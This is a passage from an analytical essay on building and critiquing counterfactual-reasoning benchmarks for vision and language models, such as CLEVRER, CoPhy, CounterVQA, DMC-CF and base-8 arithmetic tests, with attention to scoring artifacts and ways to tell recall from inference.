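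Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate groups from textbook principles in physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. Five of the researchers reviewed the groups and kept the 36.4% that at least two of them approved. Most of the rejected groups either had no clear visible result or contained faulty reasoning, so it seems hard to write a changed law that leads to one obvious picture.

Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, scored each picture from 0 to 1. Most of the score depends on whether the main subject obeys the law in the prompt, and the rest depends on the background and image quality. The table gives Qwen3-VL's score first, then Gemini's.

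| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
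| BAGEL | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

For most of these models, scores fall more from factual to explicit prompts than from explicit prompts to those that require inferring the result. Nano Banana Pro's score falls by 0.28 or 0.17 in the first step, depending on the judge, and by only another 0.08 or 0.09 in the second. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in drawing an unfamiliar scene. GPT-Image-1.5 is a partial exception, since its score falls slightly more in the second step when Gemini is the judge.

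The results for BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons before it draws, support the same reading. On Qwen3-VL's scale, it scores 0.14 higher than BAGEL on implicit prompts and 0.15 higher on explicit ones. Because the explicit prompts already give the answer, the implicit gain may not come from better inference.

The drop in scores from factual to explicit prompts is partly a product of the scoring. Lei and colleagues set both counterfactual scores to zero whenever the factual picture in the same group scored below 0.5. This is sensible because a model that draws floating droplets anyway, as in one of the faulty factual pictures, shouldn't get credit for them when the prompt switches gravity off. They also checked the cut-off against people's judgements of whether the main subject was recognisable in 150 pictures, and the two agreed 94% of the time.

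But the rule can create a drop where there was none. If a model's factual pictures score 0.4 and 1.0 in two groups, and its explicit pictures score 0.8 in both, its average rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The rule changes one of the 0.8s to zero, which lowers the reported explicit average to 0.4. This matters little for Nano Banana Pro, which rarely fails the factual prompt, but more for a model like BAGEL.

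The judging instructions also differed. Qwen3-VL could give a high score for the factual prompt despite minor flaws, but it was told to look for flaws and mark harshly for the explicit and implicit prompts. Lei and colleagues added the harsher instructions because Qwen3-VL had given high scores to pictures that ignored the changed law. The explicit and implicit prompts share the zero rule and the same instructions, so the gap between their scores is the fairer measure of inference.

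In a separate test, Lei and colleagues used simple symbols in place of realistic scenes, with rules such as gravity pulling to the left. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 with the normal rules and 0.52 with the changed ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both. Both models performed about as poorly with the normal rules as with the changed ones, so recall of the real world can't fully explain their low scores.

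### Separating errors of seeing from errors of inference

Suppose a photograph shows two cats asleep on a sofa and a third on a TV screen. A model answers that three cats would be visible if the TV were off. It may not have detected that one cat was on the screen, or it may have detected this but failed to infer that the cat would disappear. A few extra questions can help distinguish these errors.

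| Test | What the model gets | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual query | The photograph, and "How many cats are visible, including any on the TV?" | 3 |
| Location query | The photograph, and "How many of them are on the TV?" | 1 |
| Counterfactual query | The photograph, and "How many would be visible if the TV were off?" | 2 |
| Description | A written description of the scene, and the counterfactual query | 2 |
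| No picture | The counterfactual query alone | Cannot be determined |

The factual query should come first, because a model that fails it can't be expected to get the counterfactual one right except by luck. C-VQA also contains 3,000 computer-generated puzzles about flowers inside coloured shapes and dots inside circles, each with four answer options. One version of InstructBLIP got 26.9% of the factual queries and 25.7% of the counterfactual ones right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its answers were random when Zhang and colleagues asked it only to count the flowers, so its counterfactual score doesn't measure its ability to reason.

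The factual queries include one about location because a model can count three cats without identifying where they are. In general, the factual queries need to cover every detail that the counterfactual answer depends on.

Comparing the model's counterfactual answer with its description of the photograph also helps separate perception errors from reasoning errors. If the model reports four cats, one of them on the TV, and then answers that three would remain, it has misread the photograph but reasoned correctly from its own description. An answer key that accepts only 2 would mark the answer wrong without showing which step failed.

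A model can pick up a detail in an image and still answer the factual query wrongly. Vo and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision, a small model that said "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder, and the classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The whole model was right 50% of the time, which is chance. The encoder's output therefore contained the information, although the classifier had the advantage of about 5,600 training pictures. The whole model was also bad at counting, since it reached only 66% on plain rectangles, where there is no usual number to remember.

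A model given the written description doesn't have to interpret the photograph. If it answers 2 from the description but 3 from the photograph, it misread the photograph. If it answers 3 both times, it probably failed at the inference. A person who has checked the picture should write the description and include some irrelevant details, such as a lamp or a dog. If the description lists only the cats and the TV, the model doesn't have to work out which details are relevant.

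ViperGPT allows a similar comparison because it writes out its reasoning as a program. On the flower puzzles, the program was often correct, but ViperGPT had no tool to check whether a flower was inside a shape. On real photographs, errors were more often in the program itself.

Testing without the picture shows whether a question gives away its own answer. Some C-VQA questions would fail this test. Another example that ChatGPT had to imitate is the question of how many oranges there would be if someone ate them all, and the answer is zero whatever the photograph shows. Every version of the test has to offer "cannot be determined" as an option for the cats example, as with the parking story.

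A model may treat a missing picture as a technical fault and refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues instead cover only the part of the picture that holds the evidence, such as the shirt when the question is what the shirt says, so the correct answer becomes "unknown". In other copies they cover something irrelevant, and the correct answer stays the same. Without those copies, a model could learn to say "unknown" whenever part of the picture is covered. They use this method to train models, but it also works as a test.

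The designer has to choose what to cover separately for each query in a pair. A patch over the TV screen makes the factual query unanswerable, because it could hide any number of cats. But the answer to the counterfactual query is still 2, because turning the TV off would remove whatever was on the screen. To make that query unanswerable, the designer has to cover the sofa.

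## Building pairs from video and simulated physics

A photograph can't show what would have happened next, so a person has to supply the answer about the stool or the TV. In a simulated video, a program called a physics engine calculates how the objects move and collide, so the designer can get the answer by changing one thing, running the scene again and seeing what is different.

### Removing an object

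Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) generated 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop for *CLEVRER*. The benchmark's 37,253 counterfactual questions ask what would happen if one of the objects were removed. Each question lists up to four events, such as a collision between a cube and a red object, and the model has to judge whether each one would happen. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a survey, credits *CLEVRER* with founding a new subfield.

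Yi and colleagues don't explain how they computed the answer key, but a simulator makes this easy. A program can delete the object, start everything else at the same position and velocity as before, and recalculate the collisions.

Suppose a green ball rolls towards a stationary red cube, but a grey ball knocks the cube out of the way before the green ball reaches it. The factual query is whether the green ball hits the cube, and the answer is "no". The counterfactual query is whether the green ball would have hit the cube if the grey ball had not been there, and the answer is "yes".

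| Role | Variable | Factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (X) | Whether the grey ball is in the scene | Yes | No |
| Covariates (Z) | Starting position of the cube; starting position and velocity of the green ball | As in the video | The same |
| Mediator (M) | Where the cube is when the green ball arrives | Off to one side | In the ball's path |
| Outcome (Y) | Whether the green ball hits the cube | No | Yes |

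A model that removes the grey ball but leaves the cube off to one side has failed to update the mediator, so it will answer "no" to both queries.

The same video can also provide an answer-preserving pair. If a blue cylinder hits a yellow cube at the far end of the table, out of the grey ball's reach, the collision will happen with or without the ball. Yi and colleagues balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect options but didn't match each counterfactual question with a factual one, so a designer who wants pairs has to match the questions.

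### What rerunning the scene adds

In 2019, the best existing model that Yi and colleagues trained got every option right on 25.1% of the counterfactual questions. A system they built for the task, which learned how objects move, reached 42.2%. In *Asking the World*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer systems on 1,000 of the videos. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each system got every option right. Explanatory questions ask what caused an event, and predictive ones ask what happens after the video ends.

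| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the video | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| ATW | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

Without the video, Gemini 3 Flash did no better than chance on the counterfactual questions, so their wording reveals little about the answers. The wording of the explanatory questions reveals more, since the model answered 27% of them correctly without the video.

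GPT-5.5 did much worse on counterfactual questions than on predictive ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because only two options must be judged correctly in a predictive question, but up to four in a counterfactual one. GPT-5.5 also judged only 76.7% of individual counterfactual options correctly, compared with 90.7% of predictive options. It received only eight frames from each video, while the Gemini models received the whole video, so its score may understate what it can do.

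The last two systems rebuild the scene in a simulator and run it again. *PhysMind* (2026) offers a reason this helps so much with counterfactual questions. A model can often predict the next few seconds by extending motion it has seen, but the collision between the green ball and the cube never appears in the video.

ATW, the system in *Asking the World*, follows Pearl's three steps quite closely. It adjusts the simulated objects until they move as they do in the video (abduction), removes an object (action), and runs the simulation (prediction).

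Zeng and colleagues tested parts of the system on 100 scenes. Given the objects' outlines and tracks but no simulator, Gemini 3 Flash answered 9.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly, about the same as random guessing. Building and running a simulation once raised this to 70.8%. A cruder search for the physical parameters, which made the simulation fit the video less closely, lowered accuracy over all question types from 83% to about 43%.

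The tracks recorded where everything was, so Gemini 3 Flash probably failed at inference rather than perception, although a language model may also struggle to use long lists of coordinates. ATW's 75% shows that the model can set up the right experiment and have a program compute the physics, but not that it has learned to work out collisions itself.

### Inferring hidden mass and friction

Patel, Gokhale and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRIPP-VQA* that all objects in CLEVRER have identical physical properties. In their own simulated videos, each object has a mass of either 2 or 14, which can't be seen directly but can be inferred from collisions.

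Suppose a ball with a mass of 2 rolls at a speed of 14 head-on into a stationary cube, with no friction or loss of energy. If the cube also has a mass of 2, the ball stops and the cube moves off at 14. If the cube has a mass of 14, the ball bounces back at 10.5 and the cube moves off at 3.5.

The video shows the ball bouncing back, which means that the cube's mass is 14. The counterfactual query is how fast the cube would have moved if the ball's mass had also been 14. Two equal masses swap speeds, so the cube would have moved off at the ball's speed of 14. A solver that skipped abduction, the step of inferring the cube's mass from the bounce, and assumed a light cube would get a speed of 24.5.

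*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) contains about 300,000 simulated experiments for testing counterfactual prediction. The model receives the full video of one run, such as a tower of blocks falling over, and the first frame of a second run with one block moved or missing. It then has to predict where all the objects end up in the second run. Mass, friction and gravity are the same in both runs. In the tower scenes, gravity can pull partly sideways.

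For every setup, Baradel and colleagues made sure that at least two combinations of hidden values led to clearly different outcomes. As with the catering problems, this check doesn't rule out shortcuts.

Copying each block's position from the new first frame predicts where it will end up fairly well. Baradel and colleagues asked 100 people to click where each block in a three-block tower would end up, and the average error was 55 pixels in an image 448 pixels wide. Assuming that no block would move gave an average error of only 33 pixels. About half the towers stay standing, and for those this assumption is almost exactly right. CoPhyNet, the model that Baradel and colleagues designed, had an error of 28 pixels, which is far below the human error but only 5 pixels below the error from copying.

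CoPhyNet's error rose from 28 to 38 pixels when the first run was withheld, which is better evidence that the model got useful information from the factual case. A simple classifier could also identify a block's mass and friction from CoPhyNet's internal state about two thirds of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People gained much less from the first run, which reduced their error from 59 to 55 pixels. Baradel and colleagues suspect that many of them expected the second tower to do what the first had done.

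CRIPP-VQA allows a different shortcut. Patel and colleagues gave each combination of shape, colour and texture a fixed mass, so every teal aluminium cube has a mass of 2. With only 12 combinations, a model trained on the 4,000 training videos could memorise the masses instead of inferring them from collisions. Friction is the same throughout the ordinary test, so a model doesn't have to infer that either.

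The CRIPP-VQA questions are about what would happen if an object were removed, replaced with another or added. If the replacement doesn't appear in the video, the model can't infer its mass from the video and has to rely on what it learned in training. The best model in 2022 got 22% of the replacement questions completely right, compared with 18% for a model given only the text.

Patel and colleagues also made test videos with unfamiliar physics, such as a mass of 8 or no friction, and most models fell to nearly random accuracy. This fits the idea that they had memorised the masses. But the hardest videos started with two moving objects instead of one, which doesn't change any mass, so the models may have struggled with anything unfamiliar. Giving identical-looking objects different masses in different videos would better test whether models had memorised the masses.

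A designer can also change the hidden property itself. *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (2024) includes questions about what would have happened if an object had had a different mass or electric charge.

### Real video

Real events can't be repeated exactly with one object removed, so the counterfactual outcome can't be filmed. This limitation applies to the 20 real billiards videos that Zeng and colleagues included in their tests, with questions such as what would have happened without the brown ball. ATW got 17 of them right.

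The problem is worse when a video shows people, who have goals and can change their plans. *ACQUIRED* (2023) is an early set of counterfactual questions about real-life videos, covering physical, social and temporal reasoning. CausalVQA (2025) combines counterfactual questions with four other question types, including planning and anticipation. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), CausalVQA's design discourages models from relying on patterns in the text. The leading models of the time did much worse than people on CausalVQA, with the largest gaps on anticipation and hypothetical questions.

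CounterVQA and DMC-CF, two later benchmarks, get many of their answers from causal graphs that a model draws for each video.

### Would the water still be added?

*Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CounterVQA, which has 3,987 questions about 712 videos of activities such as cooking, dancing and repairing bicycles. The questions have three levels.

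| Level | Share of questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neighbouring events with no causal link | 38.6% | Without pouring the milk, would the person still have added hot water to the mug? | Yes |
| 2. A chain of causes | 26.7% | Without opening the drawer, would the person have put the cucumber into the bowl? | No |
| 3. An event that never happened | 34.6% | Without opening the oven, would the person have finished cooking the egg? | Yes |

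The milk question is a good answer-preserving item. The person pours the milk just before adding the water, so a model that mistakes order for causation will answer "no".

The answer to the drawer question is less certain. The bowl came out of the drawer, so opening the drawer clearly helped the cook get it. But the cook, unlike a ball that misses a cube, had a goal and might have found another bowl if that drawer had stayed closed.

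The oven question is really a factual query about whether the person finished cooking the egg, because the oven stays closed in both the video and the supposition. Chen and colleagues' sample answer is "yes", but their explanation of the same example says that no cooking took place.

Chen and colleagues built the graphs by giving one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, four jobs. It proposed causal links between actions, evaluated them, looked for flaws in the evaluation and made a final decision. A DeepSeek model also wrote the questions. Two text-only models then tried to answer each question from a written account of the video, and Chen and colleagues kept only the questions that the models answered correctly, about one in five.

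This filter probably removes many confusing questions, but language models can give the same wrong answer. People checked a sample of the causal links and judged 88% of them correct. If errors are independent, a chain of two links has about a 22% chance of containing an incorrect link before filtering.

The opposite error affects Level 1, where the expected "yes" is wrong if the graph omits a real link between two neighbouring actions. Chen and colleagues report that the system found 96% of the true links, but they describe people judging only the links it proposed, so it isn't clear how they counted the ones it missed.

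The instructions for writing the questions also nearly determine the answers. They lead to "yes" at Level 1, "no" at Level 2 and often "yes" at Level 3, so a model that always answered "yes" could score up to 73%. Qwen3-VL 8B, the best model without extra training, scored 60.1%. A version that Chen and colleagues trained for the task scored 72.6%, no better than always answering "yes" could achieve, though it wasn't just doing that, since it also scored 71.6% at Level 2.

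Some of the other scores are hard to believe. GPT-4o got 6.2% of these yes-or-no questions right, while random guessing would get about half. It scored below 10% at every level, so a preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain the low score. Chen and colleagues don't explain it, and a problem with the answer format or the grading seems more likely than reasoning that is wrong nearly every time.

### A second change to the same video

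*DMC-CF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied more on human annotators, who collected 1,614 real videos, averaging about nine seconds, and wrote 5,317 counterfactual questions about them. A vision-language model then helped generate about 10,000 more.

The instructions for this work use the example of someone pushing a wooden block so that it slides along a rough board. The board is long enough that friction stops the block before it reaches the end. One supposition is that the board is perfectly smooth. The items below illustrate how the method turns this scene into four questions, each asking whether the block would slide off the end.

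| Item | Supposition | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| First level, "yes" | The board is perfectly smooth | Yes |
| First level, "no" | Someone pushes the block, as in the video | No |
| Second level, "no" | The board is perfectly smooth, and nobody pushes the block | No |
| Second level, "yes" | The board is perfectly smooth, and it is long enough | Yes |

An annotator writes the first question. The first-level "no" item replaces the supposition with a condition that is already true in the video, so the block still stops on the board.

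The second level needs a graph of the counterfactual scene, with the smooth board. From this graph, the method selects a condition (the push), an intermediate result that depends on it (the block sliding along) and the final result (the block going over the end). The model generates a change to the condition that prevents the intermediate result. The final result should then not happen either, so the answer is "no". For a "yes" item, the method adds a randomly chosen condition that already holds in the graph, which should not change the answer.

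The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | First level, "no" | First level, "yes" | First level, all | Second level, "no" | Second level, "yes" | Second level, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.18 | 86.31 | 87.25 | 53.10 | 73.68 | 63.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 80.18 | 84.44 | 82.31 | 39.03 | 71.02 | 54.93 |
| Claude 4 | 85.02 | 72.61 | 78.82 | 46.43 | 69.94 | 58.14 |
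| GPT-5.2 | 90.52 | 59.92 | 75.19 | 49.31 | 61.16 | 55.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 92.35 | 42.75 | 67.54 | 68.12 | 28.52 | 48.44 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 were given only one frame every two seconds, while the other models were given the video itself, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable.

Qwen3-VL-Instruct had the best score on first-level "no" items and the worst on "yes" items, which suggests a preference for "no". On the second level, it answered "no" to 68% of the items where "no" was correct and 71% of the items where "no" was wrong, so its answers did not distinguish between the two.

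The model may instead have been describing what the video shows. A model that ignored every supposition would get the first-level "no" items right and the "yes" items wrong, because the block never slides off the board in the video. Zhang and colleagues similarly suspect that the model answers "no" whenever a supposition conflicts with the video. To separate the two explanations, the benchmark would need questions about events that happen in the video and would still have happened after the change. A model that prefers "no" would get these wrong, and one that describes the video would get them right.

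### Is the graph right?

The fall in Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 87.25% to 63.33% could mean that a second change makes the reasoning much harder, or that many of the generated answers are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report no human check of the graphs or the generated answers. People rated 50 of the second-level "no" questions on five-point scales, with averages of 3.2 for how much the questions depended on the video and 4.1 for avoiding invented content. Neither rating measures whether "no" was the correct answer. The second level also has no human score to show how well a careful viewer would do.

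Even a correct graph may lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the smooth board also slopes downwards. The push still affects how the block slides, so an arrow from one to the other is right, but the block would go over the end without any push. The method would still answer "no", because it treats the arrow as showing that the result can't happen without the push, when the arrow only shows that the push influences the result.

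The sample graph in the instructions mislabels the friction from the rough board as a "rule", a category that Zhang and colleagues reserve for background knowledge and physical laws. Roughness is a fact about this board, and the annotators' example changes it. The second change can only apply to a "condition", so a label like this affects which questions the method can produce.

When Qwen3-VL-Thinking built the graphs instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini's second-level score fell from 62.07% to 56.14% on the items used for this comparison, and GPT-5.2's fell from 55.22% to 50.45%. Guessing gets about 50%, so Gemini lost about half of its lead over chance and GPT-5.2 lost nearly all of it, though Zhang and colleagues call such differences relatively minor. The new questions may be harder, or more of their reference answers may be wrong.

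Experts could draw the graphs instead. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) does this for more than 3,000 questions about videos and images. This is slower, but it lets a designer check a model's graphs against the experts' graphs. Comparing even a few hundred of the DMC-CF graphs with expert-drawn ones would give an estimate of the error rate.

### Is the extra condition harmless?

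The second-level "yes" items are built on the assumption that adding a true condition makes no difference. If that is right, models that treat the condition as irrelevant should score about as well on these items as on the first-level "yes" items. GPT-5.2 did, and Claude 4 lost less than three points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86.31% to 73.68%, and both Qwen models lost more than 13 points.

The condition could cause trouble in the block example. Without friction, the block would slide off a board of any length, so the answer key has "yes". But a reader told that the board is "long enough" may reasonably take this to mean long enough for the block to stay on, and answer "no". The model that writes the questions must also avoid phrases such as "as in the video", so the question doesn't make clear that the length is an ordinary fact about the scene and not a second change.

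A simple check would be to show the video to two groups of people, asking one group the question with the extra condition and the other the question without it. If adding the long board changes many answers from "yes" to "no", the item needs rewriting, and a model that answers "no" shouldn't lose marks for it.

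## Telling inference from recall

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model inferred it from the counterfactual change or recalled it from memory. *Better Think Thrice* argues that models struggle with counterfactual questions because their training data mainly covers the factual versions.

Recall can mean remembering the exact question, remembering a fact about the people and places in it, or relying on a general belief, such as that tutoring helps. Wang and colleagues warn that good causal scores may come from associations learned in training, citing, among other works, a 2024 critical review of causal benchmarks. The review's lead author, Yang, is not the Yang behind the tutoring example.

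### What each control rules out

The table applies five controls to the student who had no tutor, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78.

| Control | Applied to the tutoring question | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | "Drell" replaces tutoring and "vonce" replaces study time | The model knows that tutoring helps | The model relies on patterns in the wording |
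| A relation that contradicts common sense | Tutoring reduces study time, and the score falls | A common belief happens to give the right answer | The odd premise confuses the model |
| A newly written case | A new student with new numbers | The model remembers that the answer is 85 | The model relies on a general belief about tutoring |
| Answer-changing and answer-preserving pairs | Pass marks of 80 and 75 | The model always copies or always reverses the factual answer | The model remembers both answers |
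| The question without the case | "Would the student have passed with a tutor?" and nothing else | The question gives away its own answer | Details in the case trigger a memory |

Invented names are the easiest control to apply, but they aren't enough on their own. CLadder and CounterBench both use them, and a simple classifier could still predict many of the answers in both benchmarks.

A relation that contradicts common sense is a stronger test because it makes the familiar answer wrong. Suppose tutored students at this school study 2 hours less each week instead of 4 hours more, perhaps because the sessions take up their evenings. With a tutor, the student would then have studied 3 hours and scored 70 + 4.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 76, two points lower than without one. The correct answer to "Would tutoring have raised the score?" is now "no".

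The benchmark still needs the ordinary version, where the answer is "yes". Without it, a model could score well by giving the surprising answer whenever a premise looks strange. With both versions, a model that always relies on the common belief gets only one right.

A newly written case loses its value over time because publishing it may add it to the next model's training data. A program that generates new versions avoids this problem.

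A designer can easily ask every question without its case. If a model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right that way, then a score of 90% with the case is little evidence that it inferred its answers from the case. Each question type needs its own check, because some types are easier to answer from the question alone, as the explanatory questions about the CLEVRER videos were.

### Sums in another number base

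Changing the rules of a familiar task can also make remembered answers wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. For example, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and invented a version of Python that numbers list items from 1. The arithmetic problems in Yang and colleagues' collection come from this study.

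For example, to add 14 and 57 in base 10, the solver first adds 4 and 7 to get 11, then writes 1 and carries 1. The next column is 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 71.

In base 8 there are no digits above 7, and a column carries when it reaches eight. Eleven is one eight and three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. The next column is again 7, so the answer is 73. (In ordinary numbers, this is 12 + 47 = 59.)

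A model that answers 71 has added in base 10 instead of base 8. One that answers 107 has probably added in base 10 and then converted the sum to base 8.

A model may answer 71 because it misinterpreted the instruction, or because it interpreted the instruction correctly but still used ordinary base-10 addition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next after a given one. In base 8, 20 comes after 17, so a model that answers 18 has misinterpreted the instruction. If it answers 20 but still gives 71 for the sum, the error is in the addition.

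The arithmetic task includes only sums whose answer in the other base differs from the base-10 answer. This excludes 14 + 52, for example, which is 66 in both bases. The programming task likewise includes only the 113 of 969 test cases whose output changes when numbering starts from 1. If all 969 had been scored, a model that ignored the new rule could have got 88% right.

However, Wu and colleagues drew a separate sample of sums for each base, so the arithmetic sums are not matched pairs. Many base-16 sums can't have a base-10 partner, because base 16 uses the letters A to F for the digits ten to fifteen. A typical sum is EC + DD. The last column is 12 + 13 = 25, which is one sixteen and nine, so the solver writes 9 and carries 1. The next column is 14 + 13 + 1 = 28, which is one sixteen and twelve, or 1C, so the answer is 1C9.

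The base-16 sum EC + DD can't be written with the same digits in base 10, which has no E, C or D. Converting it to base 10 gives 236 + 221 = 457, but this is a different task, with three columns instead of two and no carrying. If every two-digit number is equally likely, only about one in seven base-16 sums has no letters in the two numbers being added and so could be paired with a base-10 sum that uses the same digits.

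In the separate samples, the base-8 sums are also harder on average than the base-10 sums, even for a solver equally familiar with both bases. A base-8 sum without a carry has the same answer in base 10, so the test includes only base-8 sums that need a carry. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 don't need one.

### Harder, or only less familiar?

The 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 consistently did worse under the changed rules. Some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, a far larger drop than the extra carrying could explain. On most tasks the models still beat random guessing, so they had some ability to apply the changed rules.

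Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some changed tasks may simply be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. A model asked to name a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key might first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step.

The best evidence that familiarity mattered comes from comparing the changed versions. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are more common in training text. Difficulty doesn't explain the order, because base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, and base 16 has more new digits than base 11. Similarly, GPT-4's best result on an altered guitar was with "drop D", a tuning that many guitarists use.

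With up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's scores in other bases came closer to its base-10 score, but the gap was still large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four. They attribute this to memorisation, which is plausible for two-digit sums because there are only 8,100 of them. But there are 81 million four-digit sums, and no model is likely to have memorised most of them. It is more likely that GPT-4 had a well-practised method for base 10 that it couldn't fully transfer to other bases. A drop under changed rules can therefore show a narrow skill rather than remembered answers.

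The results for recent reasoning models don't settle whether they infer their answers or recall them. On the arithmetic set, with the correct variables and causal graph supplied, Yang and colleagues report F1 scores for the counterfactual outcome of 82.7 for GPT-5 and 80.9 for o4-mini. They don't report a base-10 score under the same conditions, so any drop from base 10 can't be measured. Adding two-digit numbers step by step should also be easy for GPT-5, so some of the lost points may come from the annotations or the grading.

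### Premises that conflict with stored knowledge

Changed facts raise a further problem because a model sometimes has to recall other facts to answer correctly. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To reach the expected answer, Italy, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but recall that the tower is in Paris.

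Using invented names would remove both facts, so the text would have to say where the tower is. This would test inference more cleanly, but it would no longer show whether a model can use some of its knowledge and set aside the rest. Yamin and colleagues also ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada. The answer is still France, so a model that moves the tower whenever it reads about a moved city will get this question wrong.

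Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with yes-or-no questions about causes. The table shows approximate results without extra training.

| How the premise relates to stored knowledge | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces it | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% or more |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
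| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score to about 90% when the premise added something new, but barely helped when the premise contradicted what the model had already learned. Yamin and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is later training, when developers reward models for factual answers.

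The near-chance scores are weaker evidence of recall than they seem, because the examples are doubtful. If rain expands deserts, cacti may gain more land, but too much water can also rot their roots. The premise leaves open whether the rain still has its usual effects, so a careful reader could answer either way. Timmy's health is also uncertain, since the question omits what else he eats.

A score of 50% is also hard to interpret by itself. If the familiar answer were wrong in every item, a model that always relied on memory would score 0%. A model could score near 50% by guessing, or by switching between memory and the premise, which is how Yamin and colleagues describe the responses. Asking a matching question without the premise would show what each model answers from memory, and therefore which of its answers with the premise followed memory.

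### Separating belief from difficulty

A better way to distinguish recall from difficulty is to include equally difficult items where the familiar answer is right and where it is wrong. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark of 1,800 logical arguments. Half the arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and half have conclusions that are true in the real world. The four arguments below are illustrations.

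| Argument | Valid? | True conclusion? | Answer from belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Siamese are cats. All cats are felines. So all Siamese are felines. | Yes | Yes | "Valid", which is right |
| All felines are cats. All cats are Siamese. So all felines are Siamese. | Yes | No | "Invalid", which is wrong |
| All Siamese are felines. All cats are felines. So all Siamese are cats. | No | Yes | "Valid", which is wrong |
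| All cats are felines. All Siamese are felines. So all cats are Siamese. | No | No | "Invalid", which is right |

If strange content only made the task harder, a model would do worse with false conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. A model that judges arguments by whether their conclusions are believable would do worse with false conclusions when the argument is valid, but better with them when it is invalid.

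Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models, all now out of date, on this benchmark and five other datasets. Accuracy averaged 72% when the content agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it didn't. Their main comparison covers only valid arguments, so it can't show whether the advantage reverses for invalid ones.

They have two other reasons to think that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. First, longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap. This is only partly convincing, because more complex *forms* of argument did widen it. The gap was small for the simplest forms and more than 30 points for two forms that involve negation.

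The other evidence is stronger. Asking the models first whether the conclusion was believable halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4. That question doesn't help with the logic, so it should have made little difference if the models had found these arguments too hard. Stored beliefs were probably interfering with reasoning that the models could do.

### Replacing every name and number

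In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to whole documents rather than short, artificial logical arguments. They took 100 texts about well-known subjects, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. The sentences otherwise stay almost the same, and so do the steps needed to answer each question.

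Random replacements would soon produce nonsense, so each document has rules that preserve its logic:

- If the text mentions "the 10 selected players", the new number must be at least 2.
- If 9 injured and 5 dead make fourteen casualties, the new numbers must also add up.
- Events must stay in the same order.
- New values must be fairly close to the old ones, so that nobody lives to the age of 800.

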